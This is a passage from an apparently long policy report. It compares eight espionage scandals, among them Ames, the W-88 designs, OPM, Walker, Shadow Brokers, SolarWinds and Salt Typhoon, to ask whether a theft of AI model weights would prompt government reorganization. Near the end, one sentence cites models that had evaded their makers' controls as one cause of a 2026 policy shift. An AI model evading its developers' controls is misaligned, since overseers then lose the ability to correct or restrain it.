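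Rudman's panel mostly sided with the intelligence assessment. It rejected both the claim that China had learned very little and the claim that China had nearly duplicated the W-88. The evidence allowed "plausible inferences" about most suspected thefts from the laboratories but did not prove them, and the damage might be "unknowable". The panel also thought that leaders in Congress and the executive branch had oversimplified and exaggerated.

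Congress reorganized the laboratories anyway. House and Senate negotiators added a National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to the annual defense bill on August 5, 1999, and Clinton signed the bill on October 5, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy*. He signed it seven months after the first newspaper story and two months before prosecutors charged Lee. The NNSA took over the weapons laboratories as a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department. Its staff would answer to its administrator and the energy secretary but not to the rest of the department.

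Disarmament Diplomacy's *Struggle Continues over DOE Reform* (1999) reported that Clinton had serious reservations about the new agency's powers. When he signed the bill, he told Energy Secretary Bill Richardson to do the administrator's job himself, which largely defeated the purpose of separating the two jobs. The Senate did not confirm the NNSA's first administrator until June 2000.

### Why Congress could act without proof

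The case for reform rested on the Energy Department's security record, so lawmakers did not have to settle what China had taken. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board could recommend a new agency without naming a spy because it had more than two decades of critical reports to draw on. Some foreign visitors, including suspected intelligence agents, had entered the department's laboratories without proper background checks. Thousands of classified documents had gone missing. In June 1999, after months of scandal, an employee could still download secret weapons data to a tape and walk out with it.

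The idea of separating the laboratories from the department was also old. A 1976 study considered making them an independent agency or moving them to the Defense Department, and another panel studied their place in government in 1985, but both times they stayed where they were. Rudman's panel proposed two versions of a new agency, one inside the department and one outside it, and Congress chose the first.

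But the scandal looks somewhat less important for two reasons. First, the department had gone through some kind of major shake-up every two to three years for the previous dozen years, so there was a good chance of another by 2001 even without a spy story. Second, one reorganization began before the public knew about the suspected espionage. In February 1998, after officials had briefed the White House on it, Clinton ordered the department to create an independent counterintelligence office under an FBI executive. The order changed the chain of command, but it was not a security shock because no public event had prompted it. The department resisted and took more than a year to send its implementation plan to the laboratories. The scandal's distinct effect was probably to bring in Congress, which could write the change into law.

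### Whether the new nuclear agency improved security

In June 2000, two computer hard drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared at Los Alamos and then turned up again. Rudman said the episode showed how little the Energy Department had done to follow his panel's advice, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). The NNSA had been operating for only three months, so it would be unfair to blame it. A year later, an expert told Congress that the agency was still struggling with management problems, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear agency still struggling with management issues* (2001).

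Later failures are harder to excuse. In 2006 police on a drug raid near Los Alamos found classified documents in a trailer, and the energy secretary soon forced out the head of the NNSA. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, and painted slogans on its walls before a guard confronted them.

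In 2014, a panel appointed by Congress concluded that the NNSA reform, at least as implemented, had failed to produce the effective organization lawmakers intended. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported that members of Congress later discussed folding the agency fully back into the Energy Department. Many of the complaints were about late projects and billion-dollar cost overruns, so they are little help in judging whether the NNSA made spying harder. The agency may have prevented thefts without leaving any record of it, but there is no good evidence that creating it made the laboratories much more secure. Rudman's panel had warned that the attitudes of the people who worked there would matter more than management charts.

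### The personnel records, 2015

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept the US government's employment records and carried out most of its background investigations. Hackers stole OPM's personnel records on 4.2 million current and former federal employees, background investigation files with information on 21.5 million people, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Applicants for security clearances must describe their debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts, so the files could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to blackmail or recruit.

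OPM learned of one intrusion in March 2014, watched the hackers for two months, and then expelled them. About three weeks before the expulsion, an intruder had entered unnoticed with a contractor's login. This intruder copied the background files that summer. OPM discovered the second breach in April 2015, when new security tools flagged suspicious traffic, and announced it in June.

The government was slow to blame anyone officially. That same month James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" and said that the United States would probably have done the same if it could, but the White House declined to make a formal accusation. Officials reportedly did not want to reveal how they knew, and regarded stealing another government's records as ordinary espionage, unlike stealing a company's secrets. That December, Beijing announced that it had arrested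 the hackers and called the breach a crime, not a state operation. Attorney General William Barr publicly attributed the theft to China in February 2020, almost five years after the breach became public. American prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with it.

Nobody could put a sensible price on the loss, because the damage depended on what China did with the files, and little of that is public. The government initially agreed to pay $133 million for services such as credit monitoring for the victims, but this covered only the cleanup. The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the U.S. embassy in Beijing because their absence from the stolen personnel records might reveal that they worked for the agency.

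The OPM breach alarmed many people personally because about 22 million would have to be told that strangers had their private details. The agency's director resigned in July, one day after announcing that figure.

In January 2016, less than eight months after the first announcement, the White House said it would create a National Background Investigations Bureau, which opened that October. It took over OPM's investigations but remained part of OPM, while the Defense Department became responsible for its computer systems. In 2019 the bureau itself moved to the Defense Department, becoming part of the new Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency.

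The 2016 change owed a lot to the breach, but reform was already under way. In September 2013 a contractor with a security clearance killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard, and the Justice Department later accused OPM's largest investigations contractor of submitting hundreds of thousands of incomplete background checks. The White House responded by ordering reviews of the system. The 2019 move owed even less to the breach. By 2018 the backlog exceeded 700,000 investigations, and Congress had voted to return the Defense Department's cases to the department. This partly restored an earlier arrangement, since the department had run those investigations until 2005.

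The Defense Department soon cut the backlog to around 200,000 cases, but its replacement for OPM's vulnerable computer system, planned for 2019, was years late. As a result, the old systems that hackers had breached stayed in use long after the agencies had changed hands.

### What the four cases have in common

None of these reorganizations required a firm estimate of the loss. Ames's betrayals were the easiest to count, but even in his case investigators had to divide the blame among several spies. Proof of a state's role was not essential either. Moscow's role was clear in the atomic and Ames cases, but Congress created the NNSA without knowing who had leaked the warhead information, and the White House moved background investigations without formally accusing China. The shock argument's third premise, that someone can show how much damage the theft did, may therefore be less necessary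 than it looks.

In each case there was a government body to blame. The CIA had ignored Ames's drinking and wealth, the Energy Department had ignored decades of warnings, and OPM's inspector general had criticized the agency's computer security for years. MI5 had repeatedly cleared Fuchs. Because these were government bodies, a president, prime minister or legislature could change them without taking power from a private company.

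Reformers also usually had a plan ready. Boren and Cohen had their 1990 bill, Rudman's panel revived an idea from 1976, and McMahon had introduced a bill before the Gouzenko story broke. Canada is the clearest exception, because it had to create most of its system after Gouzenko's defection. The annual intelligence and defense bills also helped, because Congress passes them nearly every year and could add the Ames and NNSA reforms to them rather than schedule separate votes.

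Institutions changed in all four of these cases, so the cases cannot prove that a blameworthy agency and an existing plan cause reorganizations. Most large agencies have critics with a plan, and many scandals leave the agency intact. Still, the pattern gives a reason to doubt that a weight theft would have the same effect. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, and no federal agency has been responsible for guarding their weights. Congress would have no failing agency to take that job from, and would first have to decide that the government should protect the weights.

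## Espionage scandals that left security agencies largely as they were

Four other spy scandals did much less to change security institutions: the Walker spy ring, the Shadow Brokers, SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon. Moscow or Beijing was behind three of them, and nobody has publicly identified the culprit in the Shadow Brokers case. At least two of the four did more demonstrable damage than the loss of the warhead designs in the 1990s, but the agencies involved kept much the same duties and chains of command.

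### The Walker ring, 1985

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington in the late 1960s and offered to sell secrets. He supplied the key cards that set the Navy's code machines, along with information about the machines, so Moscow could read the messages. To keep the material coming after he left active duty, he recruited a friend with similar access, Jerry Whitworth, and later his brother and son. Whitworth met Walker two to four times a year and handed over 25 to 50 rolls of film each time, according to *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter of an American counterintelligence history.

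From 1967 to 1984, the Soviets could read the Navy's messages without the Navy noticing. *Ultra and the Walker Case*, a paper that the CIA has released, compares the Walker operation to Britain's reading of German naval codes in the Second World War. The Germans did not know that an enemy could read their messages either. The FBI caught Walker only because his former wife reported him. Agents arrested him on May 20, 1985, after he left documents at a roadside drop in Maryland.

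The buyer was almost certainly the Soviet Union. A Soviet embassy official whom agents had spotted near the drop returned to Moscow within days. Walker pleaded guilty in October. Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer who defected that summer, said the KGB considered the operation the most important in its history and had used Walker's material to decipher more than a million messages.

Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger concluded that the Soviets had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker, according to USNI News (2014). Yurchenko had heard from a high KGB official that the information would have been "devastating" to the United States in a war. No war came, so the worst consequences stayed hypothetical. In June 1985, the headline of The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* called the case "serious but not catastrophic".

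The Navy promised to cut the number of people with access to secrets and to start random briefcase checks. Weinberger also appointed the DoD Security Review Commission under Richard Stilwell, a retired general, which reported in less than five months. Its members agreed unanimously on the 63 recommendations in *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), including special controls on anyone who handled codes, more lie-detector tests, and a rule against working alone with top-secret material. The commission judged the existing program "reasonably effective" and asked for very little organizational change: an advisory board, a "modest" increase in the secretary's staff, a larger role for an existing training institute, and consideration of a single office for security policy.

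The commission's membership may help explain this. Eleven of its fourteen members were serving Defense Department officials, including the heads of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and they had little reason to propose taking work away from their own department. The panel that studied the nuclear laboratories in 1999 came from outside the Energy Department, and one of its two options was to remove the laboratories from the department altogether.

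In 1985, Congress created a peacetime espionage offense in military law that could carry the death penalty. This increased the penalty for spying but did not change who was responsible for preventing it. Even the technical repairs met resistance. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, officials asked the Pentagon's users of code equipment to share the cost of converting to new machines, but the armed services refused because they had other expenses.

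### The Shadow Brokers, 2016 and 2017

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. In April 2017 it released the most harmful of them, EternalBlue, which let hackers break into Windows computers and spread quickly from one to the next. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

That May, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, an attack that locked files, demanded payment and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In June, Russian hackers built EternalBlue into NotPetya. They aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread around the world. *Ghost hackers* (2026) puts the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion.

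This is the closest of the eight cases to a theft of model weights. The thief copied a digital capability, the NSA still had the original, and other people could use the copy immediately without understanding how the NSA had built it. However, the tools were easier to neutralize than a stolen model, which can be used to look for new flaws, because a patch closes the flaw that a tool like EternalBlue depends on.

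Investigators do not appear to have established how the tools got out. In September 2016 they were focusing on a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left them on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016). More than a year later, they still could not tell whether a hack, an insider or both were responsible, and some feared that a leaker was still at work inside the agency (GigaLaw's *NSA Still Evaluating Impact of Hacking by 'Shadow Brokers'* (2017)). In August 2016 the FBI had arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home an enormous quantity of classified material. A judge sentenced him to nine years in 2019, but prosecutors never accused him of supplying the Shadow Brokers, and nobody has been charged with the leak.

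In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that a state was behind the theft of the NSA's tools and that only Russia and China were plausible candidates. He saw a problem with the popular theory that it was Russia. The tools were worth much more if kept secret, he reasoned, so by publishing them the group was signaling that it did not mind the United States knowing about the theft. A state that stole model weights to use them would have no wish to reveal the theft. Someone else may already have had the tools. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of some of them months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, perhaps after reconstructing them from an NSA attack it had observed.

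In December 2017, the United States and its allies blamed North Korea for WannaCry, and in February 2018 they blamed Russia for NotPetya. Both attacks used the stolen tools, and analysts could connect them to the leak because EternalBlue's code was recognizable in the malware. Connecting an attack to a stolen model would be much harder, because the attack code a model writes need not resemble anything its developer has published.

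Much of the anger was at the attackers, but some was at the NSA for keeping the Windows flaw secret for years. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. In November 2017 the White House published the rules agencies use to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw, and the board that makes those decisions continued its work. A bill to write the process into law did not pass.

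Two real reorganizations followed soon after the Shadow Brokers leak, but neither seems to owe much to it. US Cyber Command became a full combatant command in May 2018, but Congress had ordered the change in December 2016 after years of discussion. In November 2018, Congress turned an office of the Department of Homeland Security into CISA, the government's civilian cyber defense agency, a change the department had been asking for since before the leak. The attacks of 2017 may have made the CISA bill easier to pass, but it would probably have passed anyway.

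### SolarWinds, 2020

In December 2020, while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools, the security company FireEye found that the intruders had come in through a software update from SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software. Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor in the update. Roughly 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers used the backdoor to get further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, including the Treasury and the Departments of Justice, Energy and Homeland Security.

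The United States attributed the hack quickly by the standards of cyber espionage. In January 2021 American agencies said the operation was likely Russian, and in April the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service (the SVR), expelled ten diplomats and imposed sanctions. Officials could say how many agencies had been breached, but not what the stolen emails and files were worth to Moscow. Alarm was high in Washington but seems to have been modest elsewhere. In a poll by Leah Matchett, fewer than half of the respondents had seen even "some" news about the hack.

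President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021, five months after the discovery. The attack on the Colonial Pipeline five days earlier probably influenced the timing. The order gave federal agencies 180 days to adopt multifactor authentication and encryption. It also required them to keep better logs and give CISA more information about activity on their computers, and it set security standards for companies that sell software to the government. These were serious demands, but most of them required existing bodies to do their current jobs better.

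The order also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in February 2022. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as an advisory body loosely modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Herr (2024) gave a good argument for having such a board, telling a Senate committee that nobody in the private sector could do the job properly because incident-response firms have to think of their clients and breached companies have to protect their reputations.

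Read literally, the report's definition makes the response to SolarWinds a reorganization, since a board existed in 2022 that had not existed in 2020, though it is fair to call it small and fragile. The board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. It rested only on an executive order, which is why DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) supported putting it into law. The order had told the board to start with SolarWinds, but it reviewed a different software flaw instead. The board could still embarrass people, as it did when its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into senior officials' email blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft.

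Two larger changes complicate that verdict. The annual defense bill that became law on January 1, 2021, created a national cyber director in the White House. But the idea came from a commission that had reported in March 2020, and both chambers had passed the bill by December 11, two days before the public heard about SolarWinds. The second change, a March 2022 law, did expand an agency's legal powers. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks to CISA and lets CISA subpoena those that don't. SolarWinds helped start the debate over reporting, but the Colonial Pipeline attack and Russia's invasion of Ukraine helped get the law passed. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

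### Salt Typhoon, from 2024

News reports in the autumn of 2024 revealed that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft had named Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, says that they breached at least nine companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. The hackers also reached the portal that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. Stanford CIS points out that they may have learned from it which Chinese spies American counterintelligence was watching.

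The US government blamed China within weeks, and in January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company for taking part in the hacking. The damage was harder to establish. The hackers could see call records for a very large number of people, but nobody has said publicly which conversations they heard or which American operations they harmed.

Officials stressed how serious the Salt Typhoon hack was. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called it "the worst telecom hack in our nation's history". Laura Galante, a former intelligence official, said that if 50 Chinese spies or contractors were sitting in a telephone company's building, someone would walk them out. The public was much less interested. Mike Geraghty, who runs New Jersey's cybersecurity center, said a person on the street there would ask who cares if the Chinese know "what numbers I call". CyberScoop's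 *Officials worry Salt Typhoon apathy is killing momentum* reports that, according to officials, this indifference was depriving them of the pressure they needed for tougher rules.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, the one new body that SolarWinds had produced, was investigating the Salt Typhoon hacks when the new Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025. Its loss was the main institutional change in the months after the hacks. The memo ending the members' terms cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek, *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). Troy Edgar of the Department of Homeland Security later told a senator that the board had been "going in the wrong direction", beginning with its leadership (MeriTalk). That May, four Democratic senators asked the department to reinstate the board so that it could finish the investigation (The Record,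 *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*).

Regulation also ended up largely unchanged. Some officials told CyberScoop that before the hacks, the government lacked the authority to order the companies to act. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already obliged carriers to secure their networks. The ruling was the closest the government came to a reorganization, because it would have given a regulator a say in how private companies protect themselves. A new majority on the commission withdrew it that November. The FCC's chairman had also formed a national security council inside the agency, but staffed it from existing offices.

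In September 2026 Warner and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a working group of companies and officials, which would write security practices for the industry within 18 months. The practices would be voluntary because Cruz opposes "rigid federal mandates" (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December. CISA, which would have to help with any serious response, has lost about 1,000 workers (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*).

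Earlier measures against China have also worked less well than intended. A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data center space or network connections in the United States despite years of federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*).

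Gallagher reported another embarrassment in November. CISA had commissioned a study that warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the telephone networks, and had withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that if CISA had published it, Congress could have imposed mandatory standards in time to prevent the hacks. That seems optimistic, because Congress has still not imposed them in the two years since the hacks became public, and two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through the obscure telephone protocol that the study had warned about, among other things.

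In *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, Constantin reported on December 6, 2026, that officials had tied an AI tool, Artex, to breaches at the CIA and the FBI. These breaches may be a sharper test of whether espionage scandals lead to reform, because Congress can reorganize either agency much more easily than it can reorganize a private company such as Verizon. It is far too early to judge the response.

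### The eight cases side by side

In the table below, "yes" means a condition clearly held by the time the government responded, and "partly" means it held with a serious reservation. Attribution means identifying the state responsible, even if nobody knew which person had helped it. Loss counts as measurable if someone could give a defensible account of what the thief gained or what others suffered.

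| Case | Attribution | Measurable loss | Alarm | Public body to blame | Ready plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic spies, 1945–50 | Yes: embassy documents, a confession | Partly: the estimate of 18 months came in 1951 | Yes: fear of Communists in government | Yes: MI5 had cleared Fuchs | Partly: a bill in Washington, nothing in Canada | Reorganized: new vetting systems |
| Ames, 1994 | Yes: guilty plea | Yes: ten agents executed | Yes: outrage in Congress | Yes: the CIA missed obvious signs | Yes: a bill from 1990 | Reorganized: new counterintelligence center |
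| Warhead designs, 1999 | Partly: China had the details, the source is unknown | No: perhaps "unknowable" | Yes: months of hearings and headlines | Yes: the Energy Department's long record | Yes: an idea from 1976 | Reorganized: new nuclear agency |
| Personnel records, 2015 | Partly: a "leading suspect" but no formal accusation | Partly: exact number of files, unknown use | Yes: about 22 million people affected | Yes: OPM ignored its inspector general | Partly: reviews since 2013 | Reorganized: new investigations bureau |
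| Walker, 1985 | Yes: guilty plea, a KGB defector | Yes: over a million messages read | Yes: new death penalty, Navy humiliated | Yes: the Navy's lax controls | Partly: proposals for rules, not for a new body | Not reorganized: tighter rules |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016–17 | No: culprit still unknown | Yes: about $10 billion from one attack | Partly: aimed mostly at those who used the tools | Yes: the NSA lost them | Partly: ideas about disclosing flaws | Not reorganized: published rules |
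| SolarWinds, 2020 | Yes: formal accusation of the SVR | Partly: nine agencies, unknown value | Partly: strong in Washington, weak outside | Partly: a private supplier, but federal defenses failed | Partly: Congress had just adopted the main proposal | Slightly: a weak advisory board |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Yes: China named and a company sanctioned | Partly: nine or more carriers, unknown harm | Partly: officials alarmed, public indifferent | Partly: private carriers, but agencies missed it | Partly: a withheld study urged an overhaul | Not reorganized: rules adopted, then withdrawn |

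### What separates the two groups

Clear attribution does not explain which cases led to major reorganization. Attribution was clear in three of the four cases with little or no reorganization, but in only two of the four with a lot. Measurable loss is weakly associated with less reorganization. Apart from Ames's, the two best-documented losses were those caused by Walker and the Shadow Brokers, and neither led to a new agency.

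According to the shock argument, attribution, loss and alarm together should produce institutional change. Only the Ames and Walker cases fully met all three conditions, and one led to a reorganization while the other did not. Of the six other cases, three led to a reorganization and three mostly did not. In this small set, therefore, meeting all three conditions does not help predict the outcome. Scoring the atomic spies' loss more generously would improve the record a little, with reorganizations in two of the three cases that met all the conditions and two of the five that did not.

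Alarm alone predicts reorganization better. Of the five cases with the strongest alarm, only Walker did not lead to a reorganization, and none of the cases with weaker alarm led to one. If alarm made no difference, this pattern would still occur about one time in 14, so it is suggestive but could be luck.

A public body to blame seems necessary for a substantial reorganization, but not sufficient. Every case that led to one had such a body, but so did Walker and the Shadow Brokers, which did not. A pattern at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in five. In Walker's case, the content of the available plans probably mattered more. Two earlier reviews had already urged better security procedures, and the Stilwell commission mostly added to that list. Nobody with influence seems to have proposed a new organizational structure, as reformers did after the Ames and warhead scandals.

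SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon are the closest precedents for a theft of weights from OpenAI or Anthropic, because both began inside private companies. The government was better placed to respond to Salt Typhoon, which hit telephone carriers, than it would be to a weight theft. Carriers have had a federal regulator since 1934, most people understand what a phone call is, and one of the targets became president three months after the story broke. Even so, the rules adopted in response lasted only ten months. This was partly because the administration changed and Trump's appointees generally oppose new regulation, so the same theft might have ended differently under another president.

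### How far eight cases can be trusted

The scores involve hindsight, especially for alarm, because anyone who knows that Congress created an agency will tend to remember the preceding months as a panic. The pattern also deserves little weight because it depends so heavily on one score. If Walker's alarm counted only as "partly", which the phrase "serious but not catastrophic" might justify, alarm would separate the two groups perfectly, and the odds of the result arising by chance would fall from one in 14 to one in 70.

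The cases are also harder to sort by outcome than the table suggests. CISA was created within two years of the Shadow Brokers' worst leak, and someone who thought the leak played a larger part in its creation would move that case to the other group. Someone could also move SolarWinds because of the 2022 reporting law.

Including other scandals would also change the balance of evidence. The FBI created a separate security division in 2001, the year Robert Hanssen was arrested, but the September 11 attacks make it hard to tell whether his case was the reason. In 2017 hackers took the personal details of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a private credit bureau. The company agreed to a settlement of hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2020 American prosecutors blamed four members of the Chinese military, but the US government created no new agency in response. The breach resembles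 a theft of model weights because the victim was a private company and the culprit was a state, and it counts against the argument that such a theft would act as a security shock.

These cases exclude thefts that never became public. Governments that want new powers have more reason to publicize a theft, so public scandals probably overstate how often espionage leads to reorganization.

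## What a weight theft could reorganize, and through what steps

In most past cases that led to a reorganization, reformers had a plan ready and a government body had visibly failed. In late 2026 there are many plans for securing the AI labs, but no government body is responsible for doing so. Research on how events change institutions helps predict which plans a weight theft might revive and who would resist them.

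### How events change institutions

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) calls an event "focusing" if it is sudden, rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm also has to fall mainly on one place or group, and policymakers and the public have to learn of the event at about the same time. Officials and companies then have no time to prepare their own version of events, so critics get a hearing.

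A weight theft would meet most of these conditions but probably not the last. The company or an intelligence agency would know first, and a delay on national security grounds could keep the theft from the public for months. By then, the company and the government might have agreed on an account of the theft and a modest remedy.

Birkland also found that an event has little effect unless organized groups use it. Earthquakes prompted more discussion of new policy than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had organized around earthquakes. With oil spills, there were organized groups on both sides. Congress had argued about spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The act gave the government new powers over how companies build tankers and prepare for spills.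 AI security has plenty of organized advocates, but a weight theft would not give them images of visible harm like the photographs of oil-soaked birds.

Kingdon (1984), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, describes how specialists develop solutions for years and attach them to whatever problem is getting attention. Institutions change when somebody connects a ready solution to a pressing problem while the political mood allows it. These openings close quickly, sometimes because officials have taken a small step and feel they have dealt with the matter. Kingdon also found that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself and usually reinforces a worry people already had. A weight theft would reinforce the worry raised by a year of accusations about distillation.

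The political mood is the weakest part of the case. President Trump strongly opposes regulating AI, although a president who wants to beat China might accept rules against spying even if he rejects safety rules. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral who wants a separate military service for cyber operations, told Defense One (2026) that such a change belongs "in the beginning or middle of an administration". If a theft came to light in 2028, the administration would have little time left to build anything.

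Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, is more pessimistic. *Flawed by Design* (1999) argues that national security agencies begin as compromises among existing agencies that want to protect their own powers. The Army, the Navy, the State Department and the FBI all had reasons to want a weak CIA in 1947, and the law that created it barely defined its powers. Few voters or interest groups care how such an agency is organized, so members of Congress gain little by fixing it later. In *Spying Blind* (2007), Zegart counted 340 recommendations for intelligence reform in the decade before September 11, 2001, of which the government fully carried out 35.

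Even the September 11 attacks did not remove this resistance, since the new Department of Homeland Security included neither the FBI nor the CIA. Zegart's account suggests that a weight theft would most likely produce a coordinating office with little power over the agencies it coordinates. Corporate lobbying could also make lab security harder to reform than the agencies Zegart studied. Creating a spy agency costs companies little, but new rules for AI labs could cost some of the richest companies in the world a great deal of money.

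### Who protects the labs now

Several parts of the government can help an AI lab defend itself, but none can order it to protect its weights.

| Body | What it can do for a lab | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Share intelligence about foreign hackers and give technical advice | Monitor a private lab's network without its consent |
| FBI | Warn a target, investigate a theft, arrest suspects | Set security requirements |
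| CISA | Publish guidance and help companies that ask | Order a lab to fix a weakness |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Test models that developers submit and write voluntary standards | Require a test or punish a failure |
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Vet staff and inspect contractors that hold classified material | Apply those rules to weights that nobody has classified |

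The government briefly had somewhat more power. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department how they were protecting their weights. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. Earlier that month, Biden's Commerce Department had issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export controls. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

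The administration partly reversed course in June 2026 with two directives. The first, an executive order of June 2, mainly concerns the damage that advanced models could do to other people's software. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lists a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, classified tests of models' hacking skills, and a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to the strongest models. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of AI models.

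According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order. It is the obvious agency to expand after a theft because it already measures the models, knows the most about foreign hackers, and would probably help investigate.

The second directive, a memorandum on national security uses of AI, is more relevant to weight theft. It calls for high-security computing facilities to run future AI systems and, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, offers partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI against global threats. A lab that found the security measures too slow or expensive could decline to take part.

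Neither directive followed a theft. Klare traces the change in policy to models that had evaded their makers' controls, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. Those events led to a new task for the NSA, but did not give any agency power over an unwilling lab.

The government may need less formal power than the table suggests. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. After a theft, an administration with that much influence over the labs could get many security improvements by asking for them. These private understandings might make the weights safer, but they would not amount to a reorganization, and the next administration could let them lapse.

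### Whether the AI Force exists

Trump announced the AI Force on September 19, 2026, comparing it to the Space Force, the military service created in his first term. He did not explain what it would do, how much money it would have or where in the government it would sit, according to *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"* (Pantazi, 2026). He promised that the government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" AI and would use existing law to look for bad behavior.

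Trump announced his plan for an "AI Force" while rejecting both AI companies' calls for a slowdown and criticism of data centers, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. No weight theft prompted the announcement.

What followed fits Kingdon's theory well, because people with solutions attached them to the announcement even though it named no particular problem. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) reports that officials and executives began competing to become the "AI czar", the White House coordinator Trump had also promised. *Trump Announces New “AI Force”* (Klippenstein, 2026), from a newsletter with strong opinions about military spending, describes interest groups rushing to say what the president must have meant.

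On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he also became AI czar. The new group is probably the AI Force under another name, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and had promised the force and the czar together. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) calls it a task force and names three other members, none of whom runs a security agency: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

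The task force has a leader, but it does not seem to have a published budget, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law creating it. A task force of officials who keep their existing jobs does not need such a law, but it also gains no power over the labs. If it counts as a reorganization at all, it is about as small as the advisory board set up after the SolarWinds hack.

A real equivalent of the Space Force would take much longer. Trump ordered the creation of that service in June 2018, but the defense analyst Todd Harrison said in Roll Call's *Trump's Space Force order would need congressional action* (2018) that the president could not create a military service alone. The administration had to ask Congress for a law, which it did publicly in the White House's *It’s Time for Congress to Establish the Space Force*. Congress passed one in December 2019, 18 months after the order.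 At that speed, a service proposed right after a theft would be created only just within the two-year window for a security shock.

The Pentagon is trying to set up a different body more quickly. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. No theft prompted this plan either. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo that requires the Pentagon to choose a commander by January 7 and have the command partly working by October 1, 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs authorization from Congress, but the memo says Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't grant it. After a theft, the president could likewise give an existing official as much authority over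 lab security as the law already allows and ask Congress for the rest.

### Plans that a theft could put into effect

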